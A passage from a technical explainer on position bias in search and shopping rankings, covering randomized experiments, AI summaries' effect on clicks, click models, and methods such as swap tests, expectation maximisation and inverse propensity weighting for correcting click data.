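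Rank had a large effect on clicks in the random lists. After controlling for price, star rating, reviews and other characteristics, Ursu found that a hotel in the top five places was 6.2 percentage points more likely to get a click than one below 20th place. For hotels in places 6 to 10, the advantage was 2.7 points.

Once someone had clicked on a hotel, its rank had no measurable effect on whether they booked it. About 6.7% of clicks in the random lists ended in a booking, and this rate differed by only 0.01 percentage points (±0.6) between the top five places and those below 20th. Hotels near the top got more bookings overall only because more people clicked on them.

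In Expedia's normal order, hotels near the top got more clicks and more bookings per click. The random lists suggest that they got more bookings per click because Expedia tends to put the hotels people want to book at the top. An analyst with only the normal-order records might conclude instead that a high rank persuades people to book.

The dataset contains only searches with at least one click, so the results may not apply to people who looked at a randomly ordered list and left. Expedia also included a disproportionate number of searches that ended in a booking. Ursu argues that this doesn't distort comparisons between ranks, but it does prevent anyone from using the data to calculate how many bookings Expedia lost by randomizing the order.

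Ursu also estimated how much one position in the list is worth in money. The average was $2.64 in the dissertation and $1.92 in the 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings*. Earlier estimates, made without randomized rankings, went as high as $35.

### Does the booking result rule out trust?

Trust could lead someone to click on a hotel they would otherwise have ignored, and could also make them more willing to book after opening its page. The constant booking rate is good evidence against the second effect but weaker evidence against the first.

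If trust led people to click on hotels that they had little interest in, clicks at the top should lead to bookings less often. Ursu found no such pattern. However, a greater willingness to book highly ranked hotels would raise the share of clicks that lead to bookings, and the two effects could cancel out. People who scroll down to the 20th hotel may also differ from those who click on the first.

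Ursu also tested why people click near the top. Expedia often reserved places 5, 11, 17 and 23 for "opaque offers", discounts on a hotel whose name the customer doesn't yet know. An offer in fifth place pushes the fifth-ranked hotel down to sixth without changing its order relative to the other hotels. Ursu found that people were less likely to click on a hotel when an offer had pushed it down. Since the order hadn't changed, Ursu attributed this to the extra effort of reaching the hotel rather than to lower expectations of its quality.

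The test is clever but not decisive. A customer who judges hotels by their place on the screen may expect less of the hotel in sixth place, regardless of why it is there. The offer may also draw attention away from the hotel below it. Only about 7% of the random lists had no such offers, so the comparison group was small.

These findings are compatible with the laboratory evidence for trust. Guan and Cutrell's participants often looked at the best answer in second place but didn't click on it, so trust may have influenced them before they opened anything. On Expedia, people could look at photographs and reviews before booking, which gave them better evidence than the hotel's rank. A listener who plays the first song in a list, or a recruiter who invites the top five applicants without reading their applications, makes the decision with the click, so the Expedia result shouldn't be applied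 to such cases.

### An AI summary above the results

Since 2024, Google has shown an AI-generated summary, called an AI Overview, above the results of many searches. The summary gives users an answer before they reach the first link and pushes that link down the page.

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in 2025, reported on the browsing of 900 American adults in March of that year. They clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

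Searches that produce summaries differ from those that don't. In Pew's data, a summary appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those of ten words or more. Someone who types a full question may want a single fact, while someone who types "facebook" wants to visit the site. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the same data, controlling for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits. The difference in clicks remained, but they note that observational data can't establish its cause.

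In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment with 1,065 people in the United States, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For one group, the extension removed Google's AI summaries and moved the other results up. More than 95% of the participants in that group and in the control group said they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

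For searches that triggered a summary, people made 0.61 clicks on unpaid results per search when the extension hid the summary and 0.38 when it didn't, a reduction of 38%. The share of searches without any such click rose from 54% to 72%. For searches that triggered no summary, the two groups behaved almost identically, as expected. In a later account, Agarwal and Sen put the reduction at 39.8% and reported that people who clicked through after seeing a summary stayed on the sites no longer than those who hadn't seen one.

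When the summary was at the top of the page, clicks per search fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for the first result, from 0.09 to 0.04 for the second, and from 0.05 to 0.02 for the third. The first result lost the most clicks, but each of the three lost about half of its clicks or slightly more. The first result still received more clicks than the other two, but by a much smaller margin.

Summaries lower on the page had no measurable effect. But Google chooses where to place them, so those searches may have differed from the others in other ways. The experiment also can't separate the effect of having an answer from the effect of pushing the links down. Researchers could separate the two by replacing the summary with an irrelevant block of the same height. If clicks still fell, position would account for part of the loss.

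The effect depends on the service. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers who searched the Washington Post's archive in late 2024. Some saw an AI answer with up to five cited articles above the usual results. In this group, the share of searches followed by a click on a conventional result was 21 percentage points lower, but the share followed by a click on a cited article was 14 points higher. These readers read fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they each read 6% more articles overall. Google's users did not search more often when they saw summaries. Even if they had, the extra searches might not have benefited the publishers that lost clicks, whereas every article in the Post's archive belongs to the Post.

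Google has recently begun to give website owners click data for its AI features. *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026) reports an early check of ten sites, where the combined click rate from AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's conversational search, was less than half the rate from ordinary web search. *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (Schwartz, 2026) describes mixed results reported by site owners, some of whom saw higher click rates than in normal search. These comparisons have the same weakness as Pew's, because the AI features and ordinary search answer different queries.

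A missing click may also mean that the user found the answer in the summary and left satisfied, which researchers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) concludes that neither a click nor its absence has a single meaning, and proposes a measure of success trained on search sessions that people have reviewed in full. A ranking system that learns from clicks will treat some satisfied users as people who rejected the results if it uses examination probabilities measured before the summaries arrived.

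### AI agents that choose from a list

Some of the clicks and purchases that services record may soon come from AI shopping agents, programs that use a language model to choose products for a person. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether position affects these agents' choices too. They built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, gave three models a screenshot of the page, and asked them to buy one product. In several thousand trials, they shuffled the positions and randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and badges.

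The next table shows, based on their estimates, how often each model would choose each position if all eight products were identical. If position had no effect, every figure would be 12.5%.

| Model | Top row, left to right | Bottom row, left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11%, 27%, 23%, 15% | 3%, 8%, 7%, 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37%, 12%, 12%, 12% | 13%, 4%, 4%, 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13%, 8%, 20%, 17% | 9%, 6%, 14%, 12% |

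All three models chose items in the top row more often, but they differed on the columns. The top left corner was by far the best position with GPT-4.1 and below average with Claude Sonnet 4. Moving an item from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price for these two models, but a rise of only 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Each model received the whole page in a single image, so a reluctance to scroll can't explain these results. Position still mattered when Allouah and colleagues replaced the page with a plain text list. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first item, while Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference.

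These models date from 2025, and a new version can behave very differently. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. So a service would need to repeat the test for each model and each major update. It would also need to separate agents' purchases from people's before estimating the effect of position, since an average of the two might not be accurate for either group.

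## Choosing a click model and estimating what each rank is worth

An analyst has to infer examination probabilities from click logs using a click model, a formula for the probability of a click given an item's relevance and its place in the list. Two reasonable formulas can give different examination probabilities for the same clicks.

### Two models of one list

The lamp example used the position-based model, which multiplies two numbers:

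P(click) = θₖ × γ

Here θₖ is the probability that a user examines rank k, and γ is the item's relevance. That probability depends only on the rank, not on the other items in the list.

In the cascade model, the user reads down from the top, clicks on the first item that looks good enough, and leaves. The user therefore reaches an item only after rejecting everything above it:

P(click at rank i) = γᵢ × (1 − γ₁) × (1 − γ₂) × … × (1 − γᵢ₋₁)

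This formula has no separate number for each rank. The chance of examining the third item follows from how good the first two are.

Suppose a delivery app lists three restaurants, and that the examination probabilities in the position-based model are 1, 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Relevance | Position-based: examined | Position-based: clicked | Cascade: examined | Cascade: clicked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
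| Noodle bar | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Pizzeria | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Curry house | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.08 |

The cascade model allows at most one click per visit. Its three click probabilities add up to 0.88, so 12% of users leave without clicking. The position-based model's probabilities add up to 1.06, so some users must click more than once.

Now suppose that a bakery that only 10% of users want replaces the noodle bar in first place. Under the position-based model, the other two restaurants' click rates stay the same. Under the cascade, 90% of users now reach the pizzeria and 45% of all users click on it, more than twice as many as before. The curry house's click rate rises from 8% to 18%. An analyst can therefore choose between the models by keeping the second item the same, varying the first, and checking whether the second item's clicks change.

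The cascade model can also explain why clicks fall off so steeply when people search for a particular website. Some analysts had fitted a separate set of examination probabilities to such searches. Chapelle and Zhang (2009), in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking*, argue that clicks fall off because the first result is usually excellent and few people need to look at the second, not because of the type of search.

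In both models, γ is the chance that a user who has looked at the listing will click on it. Chapelle and Zhang call this perceived relevance, because the user hasn't opened the hotel's page yet. γ will overstate the relevance of a hotel with flattering photographs, however well the analyst estimates the examination probabilities.

### Craswell's experiment with a search engine's rankings

In *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008) compared several explanations of position bias by altering a major search engine's rankings so that the same result appeared at different ranks. Each explanation implied a different change in that result's clicks.

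They considered four hypotheses. The first and simplest was that position has no effect, because users look at every result and judge each on its merits. The second was that some users click on the first result indiscriminately. The third was that attention declines from rank to rank in a fixed way, as in the position-based model, and the fourth was the cascade model. They also fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that adds an effect for the result to an effect for the rank.

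The cascade model explained position bias best at the early ranks. Models that assume indiscriminate clicking or a fixed decline in attention both fitted the data poorly. A likely reason is that they adjust for position by the same amount whatever the first result is, while clicks on the second result depend heavily on whether the first has already satisfied the user.

The cascade model did less well further down the page, where *An experimental comparison* found that the model with no position effect was more accurate, according to the blog post *Papers from WSDM 2008 on click position bias and social bookmark data* (2007). Craswell and colleagues suggested that people may click on the first good result near the top, but scan the whole list before choosing if they find nothing there.

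Guo, Liu and Wang (2009), in *Efficient Multiple-Click Models in Web Search*, attribute the cascade model's poor fit at the bottom of the list mostly to its assumption of a single click. If each result has a relevance of 0.3, the model implies that only about 8% of users (0.7^7) reach the eighth result. A user who clicks the second result, then returns and keeps reading, may click again, which the model rules out. The two explanations are compatible, and an analyst can't determine from a perturbed ranking alone how much each contributes.

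### Allowing for several clicks

Guo and colleagues' dependent click model extends the cascade model by giving each rank a probability λ that a user who clicks there returns to the list and continues. Users who skip an item always continue. If half of those who click on the noodle bar return, the pizzeria's examination probability rises from 0.4 to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

λ can be estimated by counting clicks. If 1,000 visits include a click on the first result and it is the last click in 800 of them, λ for that rank is 0.2. This estimate is a little too low, because someone who came back, read on and clicked on nothing else looks the same in the log as someone who left. The model then estimates an item's relevance as its clicks divided by the number of times it appeared at or above the last click. Appearances below the last click are left out because people may not have looked that far.

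Guo and colleagues tested the model on 8.8 million search sessions from July 2008. It predicted the position of the last click better than a model in which users examine every result. It also fitted the clicks better overall, though not for rare queries, which had too little data to estimate relevance reliably.

The user browsing model makes the chance of examining an item depend on its rank and on where the previous click was, and it allows for users who give up without clicking. Chapelle and Zhang's model separates the chance that a listing attracts a click from the chance that the page behind it satisfies the user. Users stop once they are satisfied and otherwise continue with a fixed probability. In data from 58 million British search sessions, the model was most accurate when that probability was 0.9.

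A more complicated click model doesn't always help. On a service where each search ends with a single click, the user browsing model reduces to the position-based one, as Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*. But using the wrong model can make rankings worse. In a simulation in *Cascade Model-based Propensity Estimation* (2020), a correction built on the position-based model produced clearly worse rankings when the simulated users followed a version of the cascade model, even with the same queries and the same number of clicks.

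Most methods for estimating examination probabilities nevertheless start from the position-based model, because it needs only one number per rank.

### Getting the probabilities from a full shuffle

A full shuffle makes the items equally good on average at every rank, so under the position-based model the number of clicks at a rank is proportional to its examination probability. If rank 1 gets 500 clicks and rank 2 gets 300, the estimated examination probability at rank 2 is 60% of that at rank 1.

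Analysts can use clicks to estimate only how likely users are to look at each rank relative to the others. They usually set the probability for the first rank to 1, as if everyone looked at the first item. If only 90% do, all the estimated probabilities are too high by the same proportion, which doesn't affect comparisons between items. The estimates also include any effect of users' trust in the top results, and separating that effect requires a model with more terms.

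Wang and colleagues at Google measured how much shuffling the top results hurt users of two services, email search and stored-file search. They scored each search by the rank of the click, with 1 for the first result, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. Shuffling the top three emails lowered the average score by 14%, and shuffling the top five files lowered it by 31%.

Swapping only the first two results lowered the score by 7% for email and 12% for files. Swaps further down had no statistically significant effect. This is partly due to how the score is calculated, since moving a click from rank 4 to rank 5 lowers it by only 0.05 points. The result still suggests that a service can reasonably test its lower ranks for much longer than its top one.

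### Chaining neighbouring swaps

Swapping items at neighbouring ranks gives the ratio of those ranks' examination probabilities, and multiplying the ratios together gives the probabilities for all ranks. Suppose a shop lists three kettles, X, Y and Z, with relevance 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The true examination probabilities, which the shop doesn't know, are 1, 0.6 and 0.45. The shop runs one test that swaps ranks 1 and 2 and another that swaps ranks 2 and 3, and displays each order 10,000 times.

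| | Clicks in the usual order | Clicks in the swapped order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, rank 1 | 4,000 (X) | 2,000 (Y) | 6,000 |
| First test, rank 2 | 1,200 (Y) | 2,400 (X) | 3,600 |
| Second test, rank 2 | 1,200 (Y) | 600 (Z) | 1,800 |
| Second test, rank 3 | 450 (Z) | 900 (Y) | 1,350 |

The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the totals in the first test: θ₂/θ₁ = 3,600/6,000 = 0.6.
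2. Divide the totals in the second test: θ₃/θ₂ = 1,350/1,800 = 0.75.
3. Set θ₁ to 1 and multiply: θ₂ = 0.6 and θ₃ = 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45.

In the usual order alone, kettle Z gets 450 clicks at rank 3 and kettle X gets 4,000 at rank 1, which would suggest an examination probability of 0.11 for rank 3. That is a quarter of the true value, because the shop had already put its best kettle first. Chapelle and Zhang criticize the common shortcut of dividing an item's clicks by the average clicks at the ranks where it appeared, because those averages reflect the quality of the items at each rank as well as attention.

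If the clicks are independent, the first ratio in this example has a standard error of about 2% and the second about 4%. Their product, 0.45, has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.49. The interval could be much wider by the tenth rank, especially since low ranks get few clicks. Swapping the first item directly with the tenth avoids multiplying the ratios, but it puts a weak result at the top of the page.

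The method also assumes that the ratio between two ranks doesn't depend on which items occupy them. Under the cascade model, it depends on how relevant the items are. A swap test on two items with relevance 0.4 and 0.2 would give a ratio of 0.73. With relevance 0.8 and 0.7, the ratio would be 0.25, because few people get past the first item. An analyst can check the assumption by calculating the ratio separately for searches with strong and weak top results. If the two ratios differ by more than chance would explain, the analyst has reason to doubt the position-based model.

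Wang and colleagues compared the chained swaps with the full shuffle and found that the two sets of probabilities agreed closely on both services. The lists there had only about five results and disappeared after one click, so the agreement may not hold for a long page of hotels.

### Using rankers that disagreed

A service that has already tested several ranking programs may not need a new experiment. For the same query, one ranker may have put an item first while another put it third. If the service assigned users to rankers at random, those who saw the item first don't differ systematically from those who saw it third.

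The analyst finds items that two rankers showed at different ranks, calculates each item's click rate at both ranks, and pools the comparisons. The analyst uses rates instead of raw counts because rankers rarely handle equal traffic. Suppose one ranker handled 80% of searches and showed an article first 8,000 times, for 1,600 clicks, while another showed it third 2,000 times, for 160 clicks. The click rates are 20% and 8%, so the ratio of third rank to first is 0.4, compared with 0.1 if the analyst used raw click counts.

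Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2019) developed this method in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*. It gave better estimates than earlier methods on Google Drive's search and the full-text search of the preprint site arXiv, without showing users shuffled lists or having anyone judge relevance by hand.

The comparison is reliable only if the searches are otherwise alike. If the service replaced one ranker with another in December, the change in clicks will include the effect of Christmas. The rankers' orderings also have to differ enough. Two versions of the same program may put nearly everything in the same order, and the few items that change position may be unusual, such as new arrivals.

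### Estimating relevance and examination together

Some services have no experiments to draw on, or have users who never see the same items. For example, nobody else searches your email, so an email search engine can't compare clicks on one message across thousands of people. An analyst can then try to estimate relevance and examination together from ordinary logs.

Expectation maximisation is a general procedure for estimating quantities that nobody observed. It starts with guesses and improves them in rounds. Suppose the current guesses are an examination probability of 0.5 for rank 3 and a relevance of 0.4 for an item there. In the first half of the round, the program asks what probably happened each time the item got no click:

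P(user looked, given no click) = θ(1 − γ) / (1 − θγ) = 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375

P(item was relevant, given no click) = (1 − θ)γ / (1 − θγ) = 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25

The model allows clicks only on relevant items that the user has examined, so after a click both probabilities are 1. In the second half, the program averages the probabilities over all displays. If the item appeared 1,000 times at rank 3 and got 300 clicks, the new examination probability is (300 + 700 × 0.375)/1,000 = 0.56 and the new relevance is (300 + 700 × 0.25)/1,000 = 0.475. With real data, the program averages examination over all the items shown at a rank and relevance over all the ranks where an item appeared. It repeats both halves until the estimates stop changing.

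Wang and colleagues adapted the procedure for private documents by predicting relevance from features, such as how well a message matches the query, instead of estimating it separately for each document. The resulting probabilities were much closer to the swap-test results than those from a second model, which treated rank as just another feature. Correcting email rankings with the adapted procedure's estimates raised their scores by 1.95%, compared with 2.14% for swap-test estimates. For stored files, neither correction made much difference.

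*Dual learning* uses the symmetry between examination and relevance. A click requires both, so dividing clicks by examination probabilities helps to estimate relevance, and dividing them by relevance helps to estimate examination. Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, train a ranker and an examination model together. For each batch of searches, the current examination estimates weight the clicks that train the ranker, and the ranker's relevance estimates then weight the clicks that train the examination model.

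Their own analysis shows the weakness of this approach. In simplified form, the weight that the procedure settles on for rank i is

estimated θ₁/θᵢ = true θ₁/θᵢ × (true γ₁/γᵢ) / (estimated γ₁/γᵢ)

Suppose items at rank 1 are twice as relevant as items at rank 3, but the ranker has learned from past clicks that they are four times as relevant. If the true weight for rank 3 is 2.5, the estimate is 2.5 × 2/4 = 1.25. The program then corrects too little for rank 3, so the ranker continues to underestimate the relevance of items there.

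Ai and colleagues prove that joint training reaches the best available answer if the loss for each model has a single optimum. The ranker in their experiments was a deep neural network, which generally doesn't meet that condition. In simulations, the jointly trained ranker still outperformed methods based on shuffling, and in a test with 3.3 million real search sessions, it outperformed methods based on click models. But the simulated users followed the position-based model, so the simulations don't show how well the method works when users behave differently.

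### Different answers that fit the same clicks

If the item at rank 3 in the earlier example never appears at any other rank, and no other item ever appears at rank 3, the click data can't determine both its examination probability and its relevance. Starting from an examination probability of 0.5 and a relevance of 0.4, expectation maximisation settles on 0.59 and 0.51. Starting from 0.4 and 0.5, it settles on 0.51 and 0.59. Both answers reproduce the 30% click rate exactly, and more data won't help to choose between them. Statisticians call such a model unidentifiable.

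Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, examined when this happens in two-tower models, which YouTube, Airbnb and Yandex have used. One neural network, or tower, scores the item from its features, and another scores its position and sometimes the device or layout. The model adds the two scores and converts the sum to a click probability:

P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(position score + relevance score))

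After training, the service discards the position tower and ranks items by their relevance scores alone.

If an item that always appears at rank 2 has a click rate of 27%, its position score could be −1 and its relevance score 0, or the other way round. Both pairs add up to −1, so they fit the data equally well. The analyst can rule one out only by seeing the item at another rank, because its relevance score must be the same at both ranks.

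The position-based model can be identifiable even if some items never move and no item appears at every rank. The condition can be drawn as a diagram with a dot for each rank and a line between two ranks whenever at least one item has appeared at both for the same query. Mouxiang Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 that the model is identifiable, apart from its overall scale, if you can get from any dot to any other along the lines. Hager and colleagues extended the result to two-tower models. If items move among ranks 1 to 3 and among ranks 4 to 6 but never between the two groups, the clicks can't be used to work out how rank 3 compares with rank 4.

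An analyst can draw this diagram from the log before fitting a model. Recording how many displays and clicks support each line also helps, because a single item that moved once satisfies the theorem's condition but gives a useless estimate. Another warning sign is a model that predicts clicks equally well but gives different examination probabilities when fitted from different starting values.

A click model can estimate the effect of rank by comparing similar items at different ranks, instead of the same item at different ranks. If two hotels with nearly the same price, rating and location appear at ranks 2 and 5, their relevance should be nearly the same too, so the difference in their clicks reveals the effect of rank. In Hager and colleagues' simulations, models that predicted relevance from features recovered the true position effects even when no item ever changed rank. Models that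 estimated each item's relevance separately failed in that case, but succeeded once the ranking included some random shuffles.

This works only if items with similar features have similar relevance. It also gets harder as the model becomes more detailed. With 136 features, two hotels are rarely close on all of them. A position tower that covers five ranks, three content types and two device types has 30 combinations to connect, and a shuffle on desktop computers doesn't connect the ranks on phones.

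### An old ranker that knew more than the new model

Even when the model is identifiable, the ranking that produced the clicks can distort the estimates. Hager and colleagues cite two earlier studies of this problem. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2023 that two-tower models learned worse rankings from clicks collected under better rankers, which is a problem for any company that improves its service. Luo and colleagues found in 2024 that examination probabilities were overestimated for ranks with more relevant items.

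Zhang and colleagues blamed the correlation between rank and relevance. A good ranker puts relevant items at the top, so the model can't separate their effects on clicks. Hager and colleagues object that the model accounts for both the item's features and its rank, which should deal with the correlation. They prove that, with enough data, the old ranker doesn't affect the estimates if the model is identifiable and can represent users' behaviour exactly.

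The estimated effect of rank is biased when the model's other errors correlate with rank. For example, a booking site's old ranker may have demoted hotels that often cancel reservations, while the new model has no data on cancellations. The hotels at the top then get more clicks than their recorded features predict. The new model attributes those extra clicks to rank, so it overestimates how much being at the top matters.

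Hager and colleagues tested three versions of this in simulations with data from Microsoft's Bing search engine. They fitted a straight-line model to users whose preferences followed a more complicated pattern, gave the new model only 100 of the 136 features that the old ranker had used, and had the old ranker sort results by experts' relevance labels, which the features can't fully predict. In all three cases the estimated position effects were wrong, and the error grew as the ranking became less random. The error was just as large when the old ranker put the worst items first.

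The experiment with expert labels casts doubt on part of the earlier evidence, because Zhang and colleagues had used such labels to build their strong rankers. When Hager and colleagues replaced the labels with a ranker trained on the features, a good ranking did much less harm, so simulations may have exaggerated the problem. However, real companies often have old business rules that nobody wrote down, and these have the same effect as a missing feature.

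This failure is easy to overlook because fitting a separate score for each rank brings the model's average error at every rank close to zero, so a chart of predicted and actual clicks by rank will show a close match. The error appears among items at the same rank. The analyst can take all the items at rank 3, for example, sort them by the old ranker's score, and check whether the highest-scoring ones got more clicks than the new model predicted.

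The best remedy is to add what the model lacks, such as the cancellation data. If that's impossible, Hager and colleagues suggest weighting each display by the inverse of the probability that the old ranker would put that item at that rank, so that rare placements count for more. In their simulations, the weighting removed the error that the ranking had added but left the error from the faulty model. It didn't help when the old ranker always used the same order, because there were no rare placements to weight.

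Adding features has a drawback too, since it leaves fewer similar items at different ranks. A small amount of shuffling helps with both problems, so some is worth keeping even on a service that relies mainly on ordinary logs.

### Users who read and search differently

A single set of examination probabilities describes the average user, and the person making a particular search may behave differently. Niu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, give the example of a query that only one person makes. That person looks at the second result with probability 0.5, while the average for all users is 0.4. If the second result has a relevance of 0.6, it gets clicks in 30% of searches. Dividing that click rate by the average of 0.4 gives an estimated relevance of 0.75, which is 25% too high.

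Using an average for how far people read causes errors only when users who read further also search for different things. If patient and impatient users make the same queries in the same proportions, the average is correct for each query. But if lawyers searching for legal documents read whole pages of results, while teenagers searching for trainers read only the first two, using the average will overstate the relevance of low-ranked legal documents and understate that of low-ranked trainers.

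An analyst can check whether examination probabilities differ between groups by repeating the swap test separately for phones and computers, or for frequent and occasional users. If they do, the next step is to check whether the mix of users also differs between queries. Niu and colleagues correct each query using the average examination probability of the people who make it. Using each person's own probability would also remove the bias, but a click at rank 8 from someone who almost never looks that far down would get a very large weight.

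People who type the same words may also want different things. Someone who searches for a camera may intend to buy it today or only to read about it, and ads are much more relevant to the buyer. Srikant, Basu and colleagues (2010), in *User Browsing Models*, tested whether this matters using ads on Google. They took cases where the user had clicked on an ad further down, and so had almost certainly looked at the ones above. When the user had also clicked on an earlier ad, the ads between the two got 2.69 times as many clicks, relative to what the researchers expected. If relevance were the same for everyone with the same query, the earlier click should have made no difference.

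A model that allows several clicks but assumes constant relevance will attribute this pattern to people examining more ads after their first click, when many of them are simply more interested in buying. Srikant and colleagues found that a model that attributed the whole pattern to relevance predicted clicks substantially better than models that attributed it all to examination. Commercial intent probably makes the effect stronger for ads than for ordinary search results.

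They also found that one model could predict clicks better than another and still estimate relevance worse. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing in searches of stored files. Their model that treated rank as another feature fitted the clicks slightly better than expectation maximisation did, but its relevance scores ranked results worse than a model with no position correction. So accuracy in predicting clicks on results shown in the usual order is a poor way to choose between models.

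A better test is to predict what happens when an item moves. Chapelle and Zhang set aside the sessions in which a page appeared first, used the remaining sessions to estimate its appeal and predict its click rate at the top, and compared that prediction with the actual rate. The result is most convincing if a random swap moved the page. If the search engine moved it up because more people wanted it, that greater demand will also raise its click rate at the top.

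## Correcting clicks for position and for trust

Dividing clicks by examination probabilities corrects for position. Correcting for trust also takes a subtraction, to remove the extra clicks at the top.

### Why division is right on average

Inverse propensity scoring weights each click by one divided by the probability that a user looks at the rank where it occurred. If half of users look at rank 3, a click there counts as two, one for the user who clicked and one for a similar user who didn't look that far.

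Let c be 1 if a display gets a click and 0 if it doesn't. Under the position-based model, an item with relevance γ at rank k gets a click with probability θₖγ, so the expected value of the weighted click is

E[c/θₖ] = θₖγ/θₖ = γ

The rank cancels out. A single display gives either 0 or 1/θₖ, which may be far from γ, but the average over many displays approaches γ even if the item appeared at several ranks. Statisticians call this kind of estimate unbiased.

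The proof requires the position-based model to be true and the examination probabilities to be correct. Vardasbi and colleagues add that every probability must be above zero. If nobody looks at rank 50, items there get no clicks, so weighting the clicks cannot produce an estimate for those items.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, used the same idea to train a ranker to minimize the sum of the ranks of all relevant results. The log doesn't show which results are relevant, so they estimated this sum from clicks. For each click, they divided the rank that the new ranker would give the item by the probability that a user examines the rank where it was clicked, then added up these values. Suppose a user clicked an article at rank 4, which a quarter of users examine. A new ranker that would put the article second adds 2/0.25 = 8 to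 its total, and one that would leave it fourth adds 4/0.25 = 16.

This method works even if no query occurs twice. The estimate for any one search is very rough, but the errors average out over all searches. The analyst also doesn't have to decide what a missing click means, because only clicked items enter the sum.

Stray clicks do not distort the order of items if they are equally likely at every rank. Suppose users who examine a relevant item click it with probability 0.9, and users who examine an irrelevant one click it with probability 0.1. After the division, an item that is relevant with probability γ has an expected score of 0.8γ + 0.1. The order stays correct because the same factor and constant apply to every item. Joachims and colleagues raised the noise in their simulations until 59.8% of clicks were on irrelevant documents, and the corrected ranker's advantage over an uncorrected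 one grew. Trust is a different problem because it makes stray clicks more common at the top.

### Large weights and clipping

An estimate can be right on average and still be far off in a particular dataset. The variance of one weighted display is

γ/θₖ − γ²

For an item with relevance 0.1, the variance of the corrected estimate from one display is 0.09 at a rank that everyone examines and 0.99 at a rank that one user in ten examines. The variance is higher at the lower rank because the item gets a click there only about once in 100 displays, and each click counts as ten. The item therefore needs 11 times as many displays at that rank for an equally precise estimate.

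Clipping limits the weights by replacing every examination probability below a chosen threshold with the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, a click at the lower rank counts as five instead of ten. The average estimate for the item falls to 0.05, half the true value, but the estimates vary less. The next table gives the typical (root mean square) error for this item.

| Displays at the lower rank | Typical error without clipping | Typical error with clipping |
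|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.099 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 | 0.031 | 0.052 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.050 |

Clipping helps with 100 displays but hurts with 1,000. Joachims and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. With few clicks, an uncorrected ranker outperformed a corrected ranker trained with full weights, and clipping the weights improved the corrected ranker. With more clicks, the corrected ranker approached the quality of one trained on complete relevance labels, while the uncorrected ranker barely improved.

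They also tested what happens when the examination probabilities are wrong. Overestimating small probabilities was tolerable, but underestimating them could do real damage. An analyst who is unsure whether 5% or 10% of users reach a rank should therefore use 10%.

Their live test used a search engine for scientific articles. For seven days, they swapped the top result with a randomly chosen one from the first 21 places to estimate the examination probabilities. They then trained one ranker with the correction and one without it on the same 21 days of clicks, about 7,200 in all. They compared rankers by interleaving, which means mixing two rankers' results into one list and counting which ranker's results get more clicks. The corrected ranker won 95 queries against the uncorrected one, lost 60 and tied 102. Against the site's existing hand-tuned ranker, it won 87, lost 48 and tied 83.

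### Two kinds of click on an examined item

To include trust, the click formula needs two more probabilities for each rank:

- εₖ⁺ is the probability that a user who examines a relevant item at rank k clicks it.
- εₖ⁻ is the probability that a user who examines an irrelevant item at rank k clicks it.

An item is relevant to a share γ of users and irrelevant to the rest, so the full formula is

P(click at rank k) = θₖ × [εₖ⁺γ + εₖ⁻(1 − γ)]

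The position-based model is the special case in which εₖ⁺ is 1 and εₖ⁻ is 0 at every rank. Collecting the terms that contain γ gives a straight line:

P(click at rank k) = αₖγ + βₖ, where αₖ = θₖ(εₖ⁺ − εₖ⁻) and βₖ = θₖεₖ⁻

βₖ is the click rate of an item at rank k that nobody finds relevant, and αₖ is how much higher the rate would be if everyone found it relevant.

### What Google found in Gmail and Drive

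Agarwal, Wang and colleagues proposed this formula in *Addressing Trust Bias for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2019) and fitted it to two weeks of searches from May 2018. The data included roughly ten million searches each from Gmail and Google Drive, and a smaller set from especially active Gmail users. Each search returned five or six results, which disappeared after one click. They fitted the formula by expectation maximisation, with a model that predicted relevance from each document's features.

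Once users had examined a relevant document, they were about equally likely to click it at any of the five ranks. For irrelevant documents, that likelihood was much higher at the top and fell steeply further down, most of all in Drive. So trust mainly added clicks on irrelevant documents at the top and took few away from relevant ones lower down.

By contrast, Guan and Cutrell's participants often did not click a good answer in second place when they were looking for a fact. The type of search probably explains the difference, since people can usually recognize an email from its sender and subject. Applying the Gmail estimates to web search would therefore be risky.

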